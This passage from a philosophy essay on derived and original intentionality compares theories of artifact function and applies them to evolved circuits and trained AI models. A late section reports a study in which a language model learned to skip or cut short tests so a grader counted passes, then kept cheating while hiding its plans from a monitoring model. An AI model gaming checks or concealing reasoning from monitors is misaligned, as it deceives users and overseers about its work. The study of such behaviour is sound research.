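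In Millikan's terms, the robot's map has a derived function, as a new human belief does. But an engineer's intention gave the robot's mapping mechanism its function, while natural selection gave our belief-forming mechanisms theirs. Anyone who says that only the robot's map has borrowed content has to explain why this difference matters.

A second robot could be exactly like the first but come from a long line of self-copying machines that nobody planned. The two robots use their maps of the river in the same way, so it would be strange if the second robot's map were its own and the first robot's were not. Historical theories allow physical duplicates to differ in content, as Davidson and Swampman do, but Swampman has no history, while both robots have histories that explain why their mapping mechanisms work. This difficulty remains even if Dennett is wrong to say that natural selection has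 intentionality.

### Millikan on interpretation and design

Dennett also concluded that there is often no fact about what a state means. Many animals, from fish to humans, have brain mechanisms especially sensitive to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, almost the only such pattern an animal met was another animal facing it. The mechanism's signal could therefore mean that there is a symmetrical pattern, that something is looking this way, or that a predator, rival or mate is near. Dennett thinks that working out what such a detector is good for can support one of these readings, but that nothing further could settle the question. When the evidence supports more than one interpretation equally well, he says, "there is no fact of the matter".

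Dennett counted Millikan among his allies, and she agrees that mental states owe their functions to natural selection. But *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2000) argues that he has misunderstood how interpretation is related to design. Dennett distinguishes two ways of predicting what something will do. From the design stance, you expect a smoke alarm to sound when there is smoke because someone designed it to. From the intentional stance, you treat a thing as a rational agent and expect it to do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. Millikan reads Dennett as holding that we need the intentional stance to interpret nature's designs, whereas she thinks the intentional stance itself relies on facts about design.

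Millikan thinks rational behaviour is far too intricate to arise by accident, so when we predict it we implicitly rely on a history of selection. Suppose you can see one corner of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You would have no reason to expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm unless you thought someone had drawn a map. Similarly, a few sensible actions by an animal give us little reason to expect more unless something has designed it to behave sensibly.

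If content depends on that history, gaps in our evidence about the past don't make content indeterminate. Dennett's doubts owe much to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that one can always translate a language in several incompatible ways. If the meaning of each word depends on the meanings of many others, a translator can compensate for changing one by changing others. Millikan replies that natural selection has no beliefs and draws no inferences, so there is no network of meanings to rearrange.

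She accepts that selection leaves some matters unsettled, but she thinks they are local. A sensory signal could be a compromise between carrying two kinds of information, as a peacock's tail is a compromise between flying and attracting mates. It may be vague whether the frog's signal is about flies or about nutrition for frogs, and someone who mixes up identical twins may have one thought about two people. These cases don't make the frog's or the person's other states indeterminate. In her view, a realist can accept that some states lack definite content, as long as there is a fact about which states have it.

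Even if Dennett were right that our content is derived from natural selection, it wouldn't follow that interpreters have any freedom to decide what that content is. But Millikan's reply doesn't show how often there is no fact about what a particular word or thought refers to. Dennett describes a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which has always been methane. If its members call acetylene "glug", he says, there is no fact about whether they are wrong. Millikan could agree with him about this word and still reject his general conclusion.

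### Otto's notebook and the imagined circles

The distinction between derived and original content also matters in a dispute about where the mind ends. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with mild Alzheimer's disease who writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address in the notebook, whereas another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They argued that Otto, like Inga, already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street, and that his notebook was part of what made this so.

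Adams and Aizawa reply that a process is cognitive only if it involves at least some underived content. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from convention, so storing them there isn't part of his thinking, however much he relies on them.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that some content inside the head is conventional too. Someone solving a problem might imagine two overlapping circles, one for dogs and one for pets, with the overlap standing for pet dogs. Overlapping circles represent sets by convention, yet imagining them can clearly be part of thinking.

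Adams and Aizawa reply that Clark has confused circles on paper with a mental image of circles. The circles on paper depend on a convention, but the image may get its content naturally, as an image of a tree does. They add that people make a convention by picking out a sign and agreeing on its meaning, as when a community decides that a yellow flag will mean surrender. Nobody can do this with the activity of a group of nerve cells, because at present we can identify the brain state that carries a thought only by working out what the person is thinking.

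This is a good reason to deny that brain states usually get their content by public agreement, but it doesn't fully deal with the imagined circles. Some natural connection may explain why the image is of circles. But the left-hand circle stands for dogs only because the thinker is using it that way, and tomorrow she could use the same image to think about squares and red things. Adams and Aizawa can say that her decision to use it this way has underived content, but the image would still get part of its content from that decision, just as a drawing would.

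Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store exact pictures of pages they have seen, which they can later recall and read. We would surely count these pictures as part of a Martian's memory even before the Martian reads them, although the writing in them is as conventional as the writing in Otto's notebook. In a later reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark grants for the sake of argument that thinking must involve some underived content. But he denies that every part of a thinking system must contain some, just as a moral agent must be able to consider the good of others but no single part of the agent needs that ability. When Otto reads his notebook, his brain states can supply the underived content.

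Menary (2010) goes further in *The holy grail of cognitivism*. Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived representations differ only in how they get their content, and Menary concludes that the distinction isn't important for cognition. The distinction is still real, because English speakers could agree to change what a word in Otto's notebook means without his noticing, but they couldn't agree to change what his visual experiences represent. The line between these two ways of getting content is therefore fairly clear, but it doesn't neatly divide minds from artifacts, or even one state from another, since the imagined circle has underived content about a circle and derived content about dogs.

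## How an artifact gets its function, debated since 1998

When a driver uses her fuel gauge to measure water, whether the reading is correct depends on what the gauge is for. Kroes complained that Searle doesn't say whose purpose settles this. Philosophers give three main answers. An artifact's function might be what its designer intended it to do, what people use it to do, or what earlier copies did that led people to make more.

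The common-sense view is that an artifact's function is what its designer intended, so the engineers can tell you what a microwave oven is for. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, rejects this view, partly because inventors often discover things by accident. Teflon came out of a failed attempt to make a refrigerant, and synthetic dye out of a failed attempt to treat malaria. In each case, somebody noticed what the product could do and made more of it for that reason. Eaton thinks all artifacts get their functions from this kind of selection. A defender of the common-sense view could reply that whoever decided to make more Teflon was also its designer.

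That reply doesn't work so well when the change comes from users. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, imagines a history of the carabiner, the metal clip that climbers use to attach ropes, in which its inventor meant it as a set of brass knuckles but everyone since has used it as a connector. It would be odd for the inventor to insist that all the climbers were wrong about what it was for. In Koslicki's similar story about the telephone, Alexander Graham Bell meant it to be a hearing aid. Bell didn't have in mind the more general aim of turning sound into electrical signals, which would cover both uses.

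### Reuse

Beth Preston (not the Preston who wrote about Searle and computation) gave reuse a central place in "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998). MacIntyre's *Material Culture and Technological Determinism* (2015) describes her dispute with Millikan. Preston accepts both Millikan's proper functions and Cummins's functions. She calls the latter "system functions", and they depend on what a thing does now. Biologists call a trait an exaptation if it has a use that selection didn't shape it for. Preston thinks artifacts are very often like this, because people keep finding new uses for what they already have. An empty drinks bottle hung in a tree to feed birds has a new system function but no history of feeding birds.

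Preston argued that Millikan could account for the functions artifacts get from reuse only by letting a device pass on functions to whatever it uses, as well as to what it produces. Glasses use the nose to correct vision, so the nose would acquire the proper function of holding up glasses. But if Millikan didn't allow this, most of the functions artifacts get from reuse would fall outside her theory.

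Millikan replied in "Wings, Spoons, Pills, and Quills" (1999) that she had accepted both kinds of function all along. She also denied that a thing gains a proper function just because something else uses it, so holding up glasses is not a proper function of the nose. According to MacIntyre, she thinks Preston puts too much weight on users, since artifacts get their derived functions from their makers. Millikan had already written in 1984 that a user's purpose on a particular occasion gives a function to the user's behaviour, not to the tool. She treats a dog that fetches the newspaper similarly. Selection favoured mouths that could carry things, and carrying newspapers is that old function applied to what this dog has learned.

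This reply deals with the nose example, but it awkwardly implies that bottles are still for holding drinks, however many people hang them in trees, until somebody starts making them for birds.

The driver's gauge shows why this matters for content. If reuse gives the gauge only a system function, the needle can't be wrong about the water, because a system function sets no standard the gauge could fail to meet. If only makers determine function, the needle is still about fuel, and a reading of "full" is false when the tank holds only water. Neither result fits Dennett's view that the driver has given the gauge a new function, which it could perform well or badly.

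### Plans for use

In 2003 Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes proposed four tests for a theory of artifact function. It should distinguish a thing's proper function from an accidental one, such as a chair's use as a doorstop. It should allow for malfunction. It should require some physical support for the function, so a tea bag can't have the function of travelling to the moon. Finally, it should allow a newly invented thing to have a function, which theories that rely only on copying fail to do.

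Their own theory, which Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, summarise, begins with use plans. A use plan is a series of actions with objects that someone takes to reach a goal, such as filling a pot with water and a filter with coffee grounds to make coffee. Someone is justified in saying that an object has a certain function if:

1. she believes that the object has the relevant capacity, and that a use plan achieves its goal partly because of it;
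2. she can justify these beliefs;
3. she has passed the plan and these beliefs on to others, or has received the plan along with testimony that its designer held them.

An aspirin is therefore a painkiller for someone who takes a high dose for a headache, and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day to prevent clots. Some plans have a special standing in society, usually because recognised designers produced them, and following such a plan is proper use. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, but that plan has no such standing, so a screwdriver is not a paint-tin opener. An artifact can malfunction because proper use doesn't always achieve its goal.

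Preston replied in *Of marigold beer* (2003) that theories based on intention, including this one, fail the first of the four tests. The test is difficult for Houkes and Vermaas because they treat designing mainly as working out a plan and communicating it. A driver who measures water with her fuel gauge and explains the method to a neighbour has done both, so she seems to count as a designer. The appeal to social standing keeps her plan from being the proper one. But the difference between proper and accidental use then depends on how a community treats a plan, which brings the theory closer to the view that users' practice is what matters.

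The theory also gives conditions for when someone is justified in attributing a function to an artifact, which may differ from the conditions for the artifact having that function. A driver could have excellent reasons to think a gauge shows the fuel level and still be wrong about what it is for.

### Combining intention and copying

Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* combines two of the three answers. An effect is a clear case of an artifact's function if people have reproduced artifacts of that type partly because they had that effect, and if somebody with control over the artifact designs, makes or intends to use it for that effect. An effect that meets only one of these conditions is still a function, but a marginal case.

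Driving nails meets both conditions for a hammer. Totem poles may strengthen the ties within a group without anyone intending them to, and if this is why people keep making them, it is a marginal function. Someone who blows into a seashell to make music gives it the other kind of marginal function. Because control is required, people can't create functions at a distance. For example, you can't make it the Eiffel Tower's function to be a huge bird's nest just by deciding so in your living room.

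Artiga doesn't extend this definition to organisms, because a new artifact can have a function straight away, and some artifacts have functions they could never perform. Artiga doubts that either is true of organs. But artifacts and organisms have no sharp boundary between them, since reproduction matters in both domains, and roses that gardeners have bred for centuries seem to belong partly to each.

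According to Artiga, Millikan's theory gives an umbrella two functions with the same content, one from its maker's intention and one from the history of copying, whereas the combined theory gives it only one. The combined theory is simpler, but it doesn't help when intention and copying give an artifact different functions, as with the lamp that fails to repel mosquitoes and sells because of its soft light. Repelling mosquitoes and giving a pleasant light would both be marginal functions of the lamp. If an instrument had two such functions, we would still need to know which one determines whether a reading is correct.

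### A zip that never closed and a cure that never worked

The differences between the three answers are clearer in two cases. In the first, Artiga imagines Gideon Sundback, who invented the zip, with an early prototype that doesn't yet work. For the second, suppose healers have prepared a root as a cure for fever for six hundred years, and it has never cured anyone.

| What fixes the function | The zip | The root |
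|---|---|---|
| The designer's intention | To fasten two edges | To cure fever |
| Users' practice | None yet | To cure fever |
| The success of earlier copies | None | Perhaps to comfort the patient, but not to cure fever |

The theory that an artifact gets its function from its designer's intention gives the most natural answer about the zip. In *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, Juvshik places Millikan between the extremes on how much intention matters. Millikan can give the same answer about the zip by appealing to derived functions.

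But intention can't be enough for every prototype. In one of Koslicki's examples, someone hangs a pen near a window and declares it a thermometer. It seems she hasn't made a thermometer at all, not even a faulty one. Requiring physical support would exclude the pen, but it might also exclude the zip, since an inventor who knows his zip doesn't work can't justifiably believe it can fasten anything. Houkes and Vermaas have dealt with broken artifacts by asking whether someone could repair them. Artiga objects that inventing a new repair method could then give a wrecked phone its function back, even though nobody had touched the phone.

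The root is a harder case for the view that copying fixes function. It never cured fever, so curing fever can't explain why healers kept preparing it. Perhaps most patients recovered anyway and credited the root, or perhaps it comforted them. Millikan can say that each healer's intention gave each preparation the derived function of curing fever, and that the root's direct function is to comfort patients, if comfort kept the practice going.

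Preston sees the appeal of functions that nothing has ever performed, but gives them up because she thinks no theory can satisfy every requirement. Artiga defends them with the example of Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic product that starts as duck liver and heart. Its makers dilute it a hundredfold two hundred times, to one part of duck in 10<sup>400</sup> parts of water. Scientists who say that it doesn't work still assume that its function is to treat illness.

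The same problem arises for content with a dowsing rod, a forked stick that is supposed to dip when its holder walks over underground water. If the intentions of makers or users fix the rod's function, a dip represents water below and is false when the ground is dry. But if dowsing has never worked, no rod was ever copied for showing where water was. On the copying view, the dip is therefore not about water, and only the dowser's belief is false.

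### Kripke's adding machine

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains an argument that seems to favour the designer. Kripke asks what makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", and not another rule that agrees with addition on every sum the person has done so far. He calls one such rule "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

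Kripke argues that we can't settle the matter by building a machine to follow the intended rule and looking at what it does, for two reasons. First, a machine is finite, so some numbers are too large for it, and its behaviour fits many rules that differ only for those numbers. Second, machines break down. If a gear slips and an adding machine gives 13 for 7 + 5, we call this a mistake only because we already think the machine is supposed to add. A designer could have wanted a machine whose gear slips at exactly that point, and for that designer 13 would be the right result. Kripke concludes that whether a machine has malfunctioned depends on the program its designer intended, not on the machine considered only as a physical object.

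The same is true of Millikan's washing machine. The clothes might come out clean if someone poured in hot water from a bucket, or if the floor shook the right way while the machine was switched off. Nothing in the metal determines whether the machine is supposed to work in these ways. (In the 1920s, washing machines were supposed to be filled by hand.) But she says the same of living things, whose bodies don't come with instructions about which changes count as damage. An elephant's heart can malfunction even though no one designed it, so the standard doesn't have to come from a designer.

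Millikan instead explains function by a history of selection. She imagines an animal with an adding mechanism that selection favoured because addition helped the animal's ancestors find food. If an injury makes the mechanism give 13 for 7 + 5, it has failed to do what earlier mechanisms did to help those ancestors, and this failure doesn't depend on anyone's intention.

This seems a good reply to the objection about breakdowns, but Kripke's other objection is harder to answer. If the ancestors never had to add numbers above 56, their success fits quus as well as it fits addition. It helps that Millikan describes functions as generally as the explanation allows. In an example she takes from Elliott Sober, fruit flies live in great heat for many generations and evolve thicker skins. The skins would keep out cold in the same way, so she says their function is insulation, even if no fly in the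 lineage has ever been cold. Similarly, if the animal's mechanism works by carrying digits from one column to the next, the explanation of its success has no special clause for numbers above 56. Kripke's sceptic can still ask why carrying is the right description of what the mechanism was doing all along. Millikan's answer requires a fact about which explanation is correct, and the sceptic would ask what that fact consists in.

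### Software with many makers

The three answers also give different results when no one person designed the whole artifact. Koslicki mentions villages that grow as people build houses near one another without an overall plan. Large programs often develop similarly.

Suppose a hospital's software gives each patient a score. The doctor who asked for the software wanted to know how ill each patient was. The programmer, who had only billing records, wrote it to predict what each patient's care would cost. Nurses use the score to decide whom to see first. A patient who is dangerously ill but cheap to treat gets a low score.

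If the designer's intention decides what the score is about, we first have to say who the designer was. If both the doctor and the programmer count, the score may have two functions, like Dretske's speedometer. It would then misrepresent how ill the patient is while correctly representing the cost of treatment. A written specification that the doctor and the programmer both signed might settle what the score is about, unless they understood the document differently.

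If the users' practice determines what the score represents, it represents how urgently a patient needs attention, and this score is wrong. The same score would be right at another hospital that used the program to plan its budget. Houkes and Vermaas accept such variation, noting that a mobile phone is part of many use plans and could be many things at once.

On the copying view, the program's function depends on why hospitals kept installing it. If they kept installing it because its scores predicted spending well, the scores are about cost, and the low score is correct even if every doctor and nurse thinks it is about illness. A routine that the programmer took from an older program may also have its own function that nobody at the hospital knows about. The first version of the program as a whole had no such history, so its scores weren't yet about anything, unless its makers' intentions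 gave them a function in the meantime.

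## Trained machines whose selected functions differ from their designers' aims

The hospital's programmer wrote the program, but engineers who train a machine choose a goal and a rule for scoring attempts at it, and an automatic search determines how the machine works. The engineers may never find out what most of its parts do. Anyone who thinks designers' intentions fix functions therefore has to explain how a part can have a function that no designer thought of. The search may also select a machine that scores well without doing what the engineers wanted.

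### A circuit for telling two tones apart

Thompson (1996) described an early experiment of this kind in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. He used a chip made of small cells, each of which combines signals from its neighbours. A string of bits in the chip's memory determines what each cell does and how it connects to the others, so loading a new string rewires the chip. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. He wanted a circuit whose output would settle at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The tones were electrical square waves of 1 and 10 kHz. Many people thought this couldn't be done. It was difficult because the circuit had no clock, and a cell passes on a signal in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of either tone lasts tens of thousands of times longer.

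An ordinary desktop computer ran the search:

1. It generated fifty random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output.
3. It gave each circuit a score.
4. It copied the best string unchanged and made 49 new ones from the old, favouring strings with higher scores. It often spliced two strings together, and it changed two or three bits at random in each new string.
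5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

The score measured how different the output was for the two tones:

score = 1/10 × | *k*₁ × (total output during 1 kHz bursts) − *k*₂ × (total output during 10 kHz bursts) |

Thompson made the constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ slightly unequal so that a circuit that merely copied its input would score zero. When he had used equal constants, small measurement quirks gave these useless circuits a score that the search could not improve on.

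The best of the first fifty circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 1,100, the best circuit's output stayed almost exactly at 5 volts only for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 2,800, the output was instead high for 10 kHz and low for 1 kHz. The last errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed as many as he could at constant values without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay free. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggests that they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

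It is hard to say what such a cell is for. The chip's designers built it to perform logical operations, but in this circuit it contributes in some other way. Thompson intended the whole circuit to distinguish the tones but had no intention about this cell. On Cummins's account, the cell has a function because it contributes to what the circuit can do. A historical account also requires that circuits with the cell's setting did better than circuits without it, and that the search kept copying the setting for that reason. That is likely for a cell whose loss does so much damage, but holding a cell's output constant today doesn't show why earlier generations had its setting.

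Thompson's intention doesn't settle which voltage stands for which tone either. He wanted a different voltage for each tone but didn't mind which was which, and the formula takes an absolute value, so swapping the voltages doesn't change the score. If 5 volts in the final circuit stands for 10 kHz, the circuit's history can explain why, because its more recent ancestors scored well by putting out 5 volts at 10 kHz.

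The circuit's history also explains how it can fail without being defective. It worked over the ten-degree range of temperatures that occurred during the experiment, but when Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, the output dipped during one of the tones. In Millikan's terms, the heat removed one of the Normal conditions under which earlier circuits had succeeded.

### An oscillator that picked up radio signals

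Thompson's search found what he wanted, but a similar search by Paul Layzell sometimes did not. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the experiment, in which the search connected ten transistors through a board of programmable switches. Layzell wanted a circuit that would oscillate steadily at 25 kHz without capacitors, the components that normally provide the timing. A random arrangement of transistors almost never oscillates, so in early attempts the search had nothing to improve. Layzell therefore also rewarded circuits for producing a strong output, even if it was only noise.

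Ten of the twenty runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. They seem to have amplified radio signals from nearby laboratory computers. Copper tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. The scoring equipment sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. If someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose.

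Layzell wanted an oscillator, so judged by his intention this circuit fails, and nothing in it is for receiving radio signals. But on a historical account the tracks may well have that function, if the search copied circuits because they picked up the signals. On that account, if someone switches off the computers that emit them, the circuit no longer performs its function, because the signals its ancestors relied on are missing. Judged by Layzell's intention, switching them off causes no new failure, since the circuit was never an oscillator.

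In a later article, Bird says this circuit could construct its own sensor "independently of a human designer". Nobody chose radio waves as its input, although Layzell chose the transistors and the scoring rule. The disagreement about borrowed functions is partly about how much Layzell's choices matter.

### Training as the designer's tool

On one analysis, the search is a tool, and an engineer who uses it is still the designer, just as a sculptor who uses a power drill is still the sculptor. On Millikan's theory, Thompson's intention had the function of bringing about a circuit that distinguishes the tones. He ran the search to produce such a circuit, so the circuit inherits its function from his intention.

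This analysis can give a function even to the cell that Thompson knew nothing about. Thompson intended the search to find whatever arrangement would separate the tones, much as the chameleon's mechanism is supposed to produce whatever colour matches the background. The arrangement it found included a cell with no connection to the output. Thompson's general intention covers that cell, so its function is to help separate the tones in whatever way it does.

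But when the search goes wrong, as it did with the radio circuit, the aerial gets no function from the designer because it doesn't help the circuit oscillate. The defender has to call it a defect or a side effect. That reasonably describes Layzell's disappointment, but it doesn't explain why the tracks were connected in that way.

### Functions from learning

The other analysis gives training a role like that of natural selection or an animal's learning. The most detailed basis for it is the theory of the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Shea (2018), in *Functions for Representation*, says that an output is a "task function" of a system if two conditions hold:

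1. The system produces the output robustly, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances.
2. Evolution, learning or, in an organism, a contribution to its survival has stabilised the output. Alternatively, someone intentionally designed the system to produce it.

An output is stabilised when its past effects help explain why the system still tends to produce it. Shea lists the processes that count because a looser definition would include too much. A leak in a gas hose might persist because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it, but poisoning them isn't the leak's function.

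In Shea's example of learning, a child claps, sees a parent smile, and learns to clap at the right moments. Making the parent smile becomes a function of the child's behaviour, whatever evolution may have favoured. The example also bears on machines, because the parent may be smiling on purpose to encourage the clapping, yet nobody would say that the child has only borrowed the function from the parent.

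Shea includes design as a basis for functions because designed systems also produce outcomes robustly, but he sets it aside since it can't explain where content first came from. He doesn't set learning aside, and says that functions based on learning don't depend on why anyone designed the system.

These sources of function can conflict. A rat may learn to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. Pressing the lever then has a function through learning, though it does nothing for the rat's survival or reproduction. Someone could also use a glow worm as a switch to turn on the heating after dark, which would give it a designed function that conflicts with its evolved one. On Shea's theory, neither function cancels the other. But he says that explanations in terms of content are less valuable in cases such as the rat's, and that such content would probably not matter much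 if these were the only cases in nature. Trained machines that neither survive nor reproduce are very different from his central examples, so a defender of this analysis should expect explanations in terms of their content to be less valuable too.

Butlin (2022) applies the idea to neural networks in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. His example is AlexNet, which learned from labelled pictures to sort images into 1,000 categories. A pattern of activity inside it might correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda". Training tends to preserve the combinations of weights that make this happen, because they produce the right answer. Butlin holds that when training stabilises a feature because of an effect it has, the feature has the function of producing that effect.

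He thinks that a goal requires more than this. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward after each action, and its action affects what it meets next. One common method keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will follow from each action, and corrects the estimate by the following error:

error = reward + γ × *Q*(best next action) − *Q*(action just taken)

The number γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. In a computer game, opening a door earns 100 points and ends the game, while picking up the key earns nothing. The first time the system opens the door, the error is 100 + 0 − 0 = 100, so its estimate for opening the door rises. Once that estimate has reached 100, picking up the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 100 − 0 = 90, so the estimate for the key rises too, and the system learns to pick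 up the key because doing so lets it open the door later.

Butlin says a system with this kind of history has goals and acts, whereas AlexNet only has parts with functions. A second network could learn to copy all the game-player's moves from labelled examples, but he denies that it would have the goal, because the usefulness of the key played no part in its own learning. He also denies that a language model has goals if it has learned only to predict text, since its predictions during training don't affect what it sees next. Further training by reinforcement can change this.

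The kind of training also affects what counts as success, according to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025). Suppose Poland moves its capital to another city. A model whose only task is to give the most likely continuation still succeeds when it answers "Warsaw", because that is what people have usually written. If further training had rewarded the model for true answers, the same answer would be a failure. On this view, the designers' hope that the first model would tell the truth doesn't change its task.

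### Objections to functions from training

Butlin points out that every real form of learning comes from either evolution or design, and so has a function. He thinks this should make us more confident that training gives machines standards they can fail to meet. But the same fact could also support the view that those standards are borrowed. If engineers designed the training process for their own purposes, its products may inherit their functions from those purposes.

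A similar objection concerns who judges success. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's states can be about the world if training selected them for carrying information that helped the model succeed. When they summarised this on a blog, a reader named Wojciech Kryszak asked how such a model differs from an industrial controller that holds an oven at a set temperature. People tune both devices and decide whether they have succeeded.

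An engineer who tunes a controller by hand chooses each setting because she knows what it will do, whereas training adjusts the weights according to a score, whether or not anyone understands them. The explanation of why a particular part is there therefore differs between the two cases. Critics can still object that people chose the score, but people also chose when to reward the child and Dretske's rat. The heating controller does differ from the rat in that engineers decide what a machine finds rewarding. This is a real difference in origin, but if it made the machine's functions borrowed, it would also make the functions of a deliberately bred animal partly borrowed when breeders had changed what it finds rewarding.

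Dretske may have doubted that a machine could qualify. Butlin reports that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because intelligence would have to be a product of learning and nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed learning in artificial networks. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Dretske's letter to Dennett, in which he allowed that an artifact could acquire original intentionality by learning.

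Philosophers also disagree about whether adjusting weights is selection. Thompson's search clearly was selection, since it varied the strings and made more copies of the better ones. That fits the older account of selection, which *The Traditional Selected Effects Theory* illustrates with zebras that leave more offspring because their stripes deter biting flies. But training usually adjusts a single set of weights, without building rival networks and discarding the worse ones. A commenter on the online post *Optimisation selective versus predictive* therefore doubts that the process is selective, unlike the post's other examples, which involve variation and selection.

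Another difference is that mutations are random, while training changes weights in the direction of lower error. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think this doesn't matter to theories of content, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. They seem right about randomness, but this kind of training still lacks rivals. Reinforcement learning comes closer to the older account, because the model makes many attempts and training makes the more successful kinds more probable. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) suggests that the question may not need an answer, since on some leading theories, including Shea's, learning is enough without selection. But anyone who insists on copies and rivals can accept functions in Thompson's circuit and deny them in an ordinary neural network.

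### A model that learned to skip its tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) shows that a language model's selected function can differ from its intended one. The researchers were training a model on programming tasks, using a set of tests to check the code it wrote. They wanted a model that writes working programs, but the training rewarded a report that the tests had passed. The model found that it could make the program quit before all the tests had run, while sending the signal that normally means success. A flaw in the set-up caused the grader to count this as a pass. The model also learned a way to make the testing software skip tests.

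The table compares this habit with the two evolved circuits.

| Machine | What its makers wanted | What earned a good score | What it did | By its makers' intention | By selection in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | To tell two tones apart | A different average voltage for each tone | Gave 0 volts for one and 5 for the other | Works | Works |
| The radio circuit | To oscillate at 25 kHz | A strong output, preferably steady and near 25 kHz | Amplified nearby radio signals | Fails | Works |
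| The programming model | To write working programs | A report that the tests had passed | Stopped or skipped the tests | Fails | Works |

Users are another possible source of function, but here their aims match the makers' intention. Someone who asks the model to repair a payroll program wants the payroll to be correct.

On a historical account, a habit's function depends on how it earned its reward, so the last column doesn't mean that everything in the model has the function of getting a good score. On the same account, hearts are for pumping blood and not simply for leaving descendants. Suppose that earlier in training the model had learned to check whether a list was empty before reading from it. Programs with this check passed because they worked, so the habit's selected function is to help programs work, which is also what the developers wanted. Quitting early earned the same reward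 by preventing the tests from checking whether the program worked.

The researchers also penalised the model when a second model found a plan to cheat in its written reasoning. With enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing the plan down. The penalty was meant to discourage cheating, but it favoured reasoning in which the second model detected nothing wrong.

The selected function explains why the model quits early and why it would do so again on a similar task, and the explanation doesn't require anyone to have thought of the trick beforehand. A defender of the designer can say that this is just bad training, and that the model's only real function is to write working programs. That function matters to a customer who wants a refund, but it doesn't explain why the model quits early. Millikan allowed that a lie has one function from the speaker and another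 from the history of the words, and there seems to be no reason why a trained habit can't have two as well. If the model has an internal state that responds to this flaw in the grader, its makers' thoughts can't have made the state about the flaw, because they didn't know the flaw was there.

### Published aims

Developers now publish long descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and some of these documents enter training. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic says that its model Claude uses the constitution to produce practice conversations and rank possible answers. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026.

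Suppose such a document says that the model should admit when it doesn't know something, but the model usually bluffs. On Millikan's theory, the developers' intention is enough to give the model the function of admitting ignorance, just as Christopher Robin's brake was a brake before it worked. The model just performs that function badly. On Shea's theory, a system must also perform a designed function robustly to have it, so a model that has always bluffed doesn't have the task function of admitting ignorance. Houkes and Vermaas would ask whether the developers were justified in believing that the model could do it, and the developers' own test results might show that they weren't.

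The document affects what training selects for only if it is used in training. If the developers add it to the text that the model learns to predict, training rewards the model for continuing the document accurately. That could produce a model that recites the passage on admitting ignorance and then bluffs when it doesn't know an answer. If a person or another model uses the document to rank answers, training favours the answers that the judge thinks fit it. A judge who can't tell real uncertainty from a show of it may reward "I'm not certain, but" at the start of every answer, and the selected function would then be to sound modest.

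A gap between what training selects for and what designers want is harder to detect when their aims are broad. A program can check whether an answer is under 200 words, but somebody has to judge whether it shows care. Developers could train a model to explain the reasons behind its principles, which might help it apply them to cases nobody foresaw. But that training would also have to reward something, such as explanations that a judge finds convincing.

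Selection can, however, give a model functions for which it has had no specific training. Suppose that training has rewarded a model for following whatever written instructions it receives. Its selected function is then relational, like the chameleon's function of matching its background. If the developers write a new instruction tomorrow, the model is supposed to follow it, even though training never rewarded that particular behaviour. The developers can therefore give such a model a new function immediately by stating an aim. But this works only if the earlier training rewarded the model because it followed its instructions. If the model was rewarded because it made a grader report success, as the programming model was, its function under a new instruction is to make the grader report success again.

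## Whether a language model's sentences have meaning, and where it comes from

Training can give a language model's habits functions that nobody planned, but the words it prints already had functions before it was trained. In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) consider a user who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Most users would say this sentence is about Madrid and is true. Its meaning might come from the people who designed Claude, from the user who reads the answer, from the English speakers whose words these are, or from the model itself.

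What a sentence means can differ from what a speaker means by it. In an example of Grice's, someone writing a reference for a student says only that the student comes to class regularly and uses grammatical English. The writer means that the student is weak, but the sentences don't mean that. So a sentence Claude writes could be true even if Claude means nothing by it, and whether a chatbot asserts anything is a separate question.

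### Speaking on someone else's behalf

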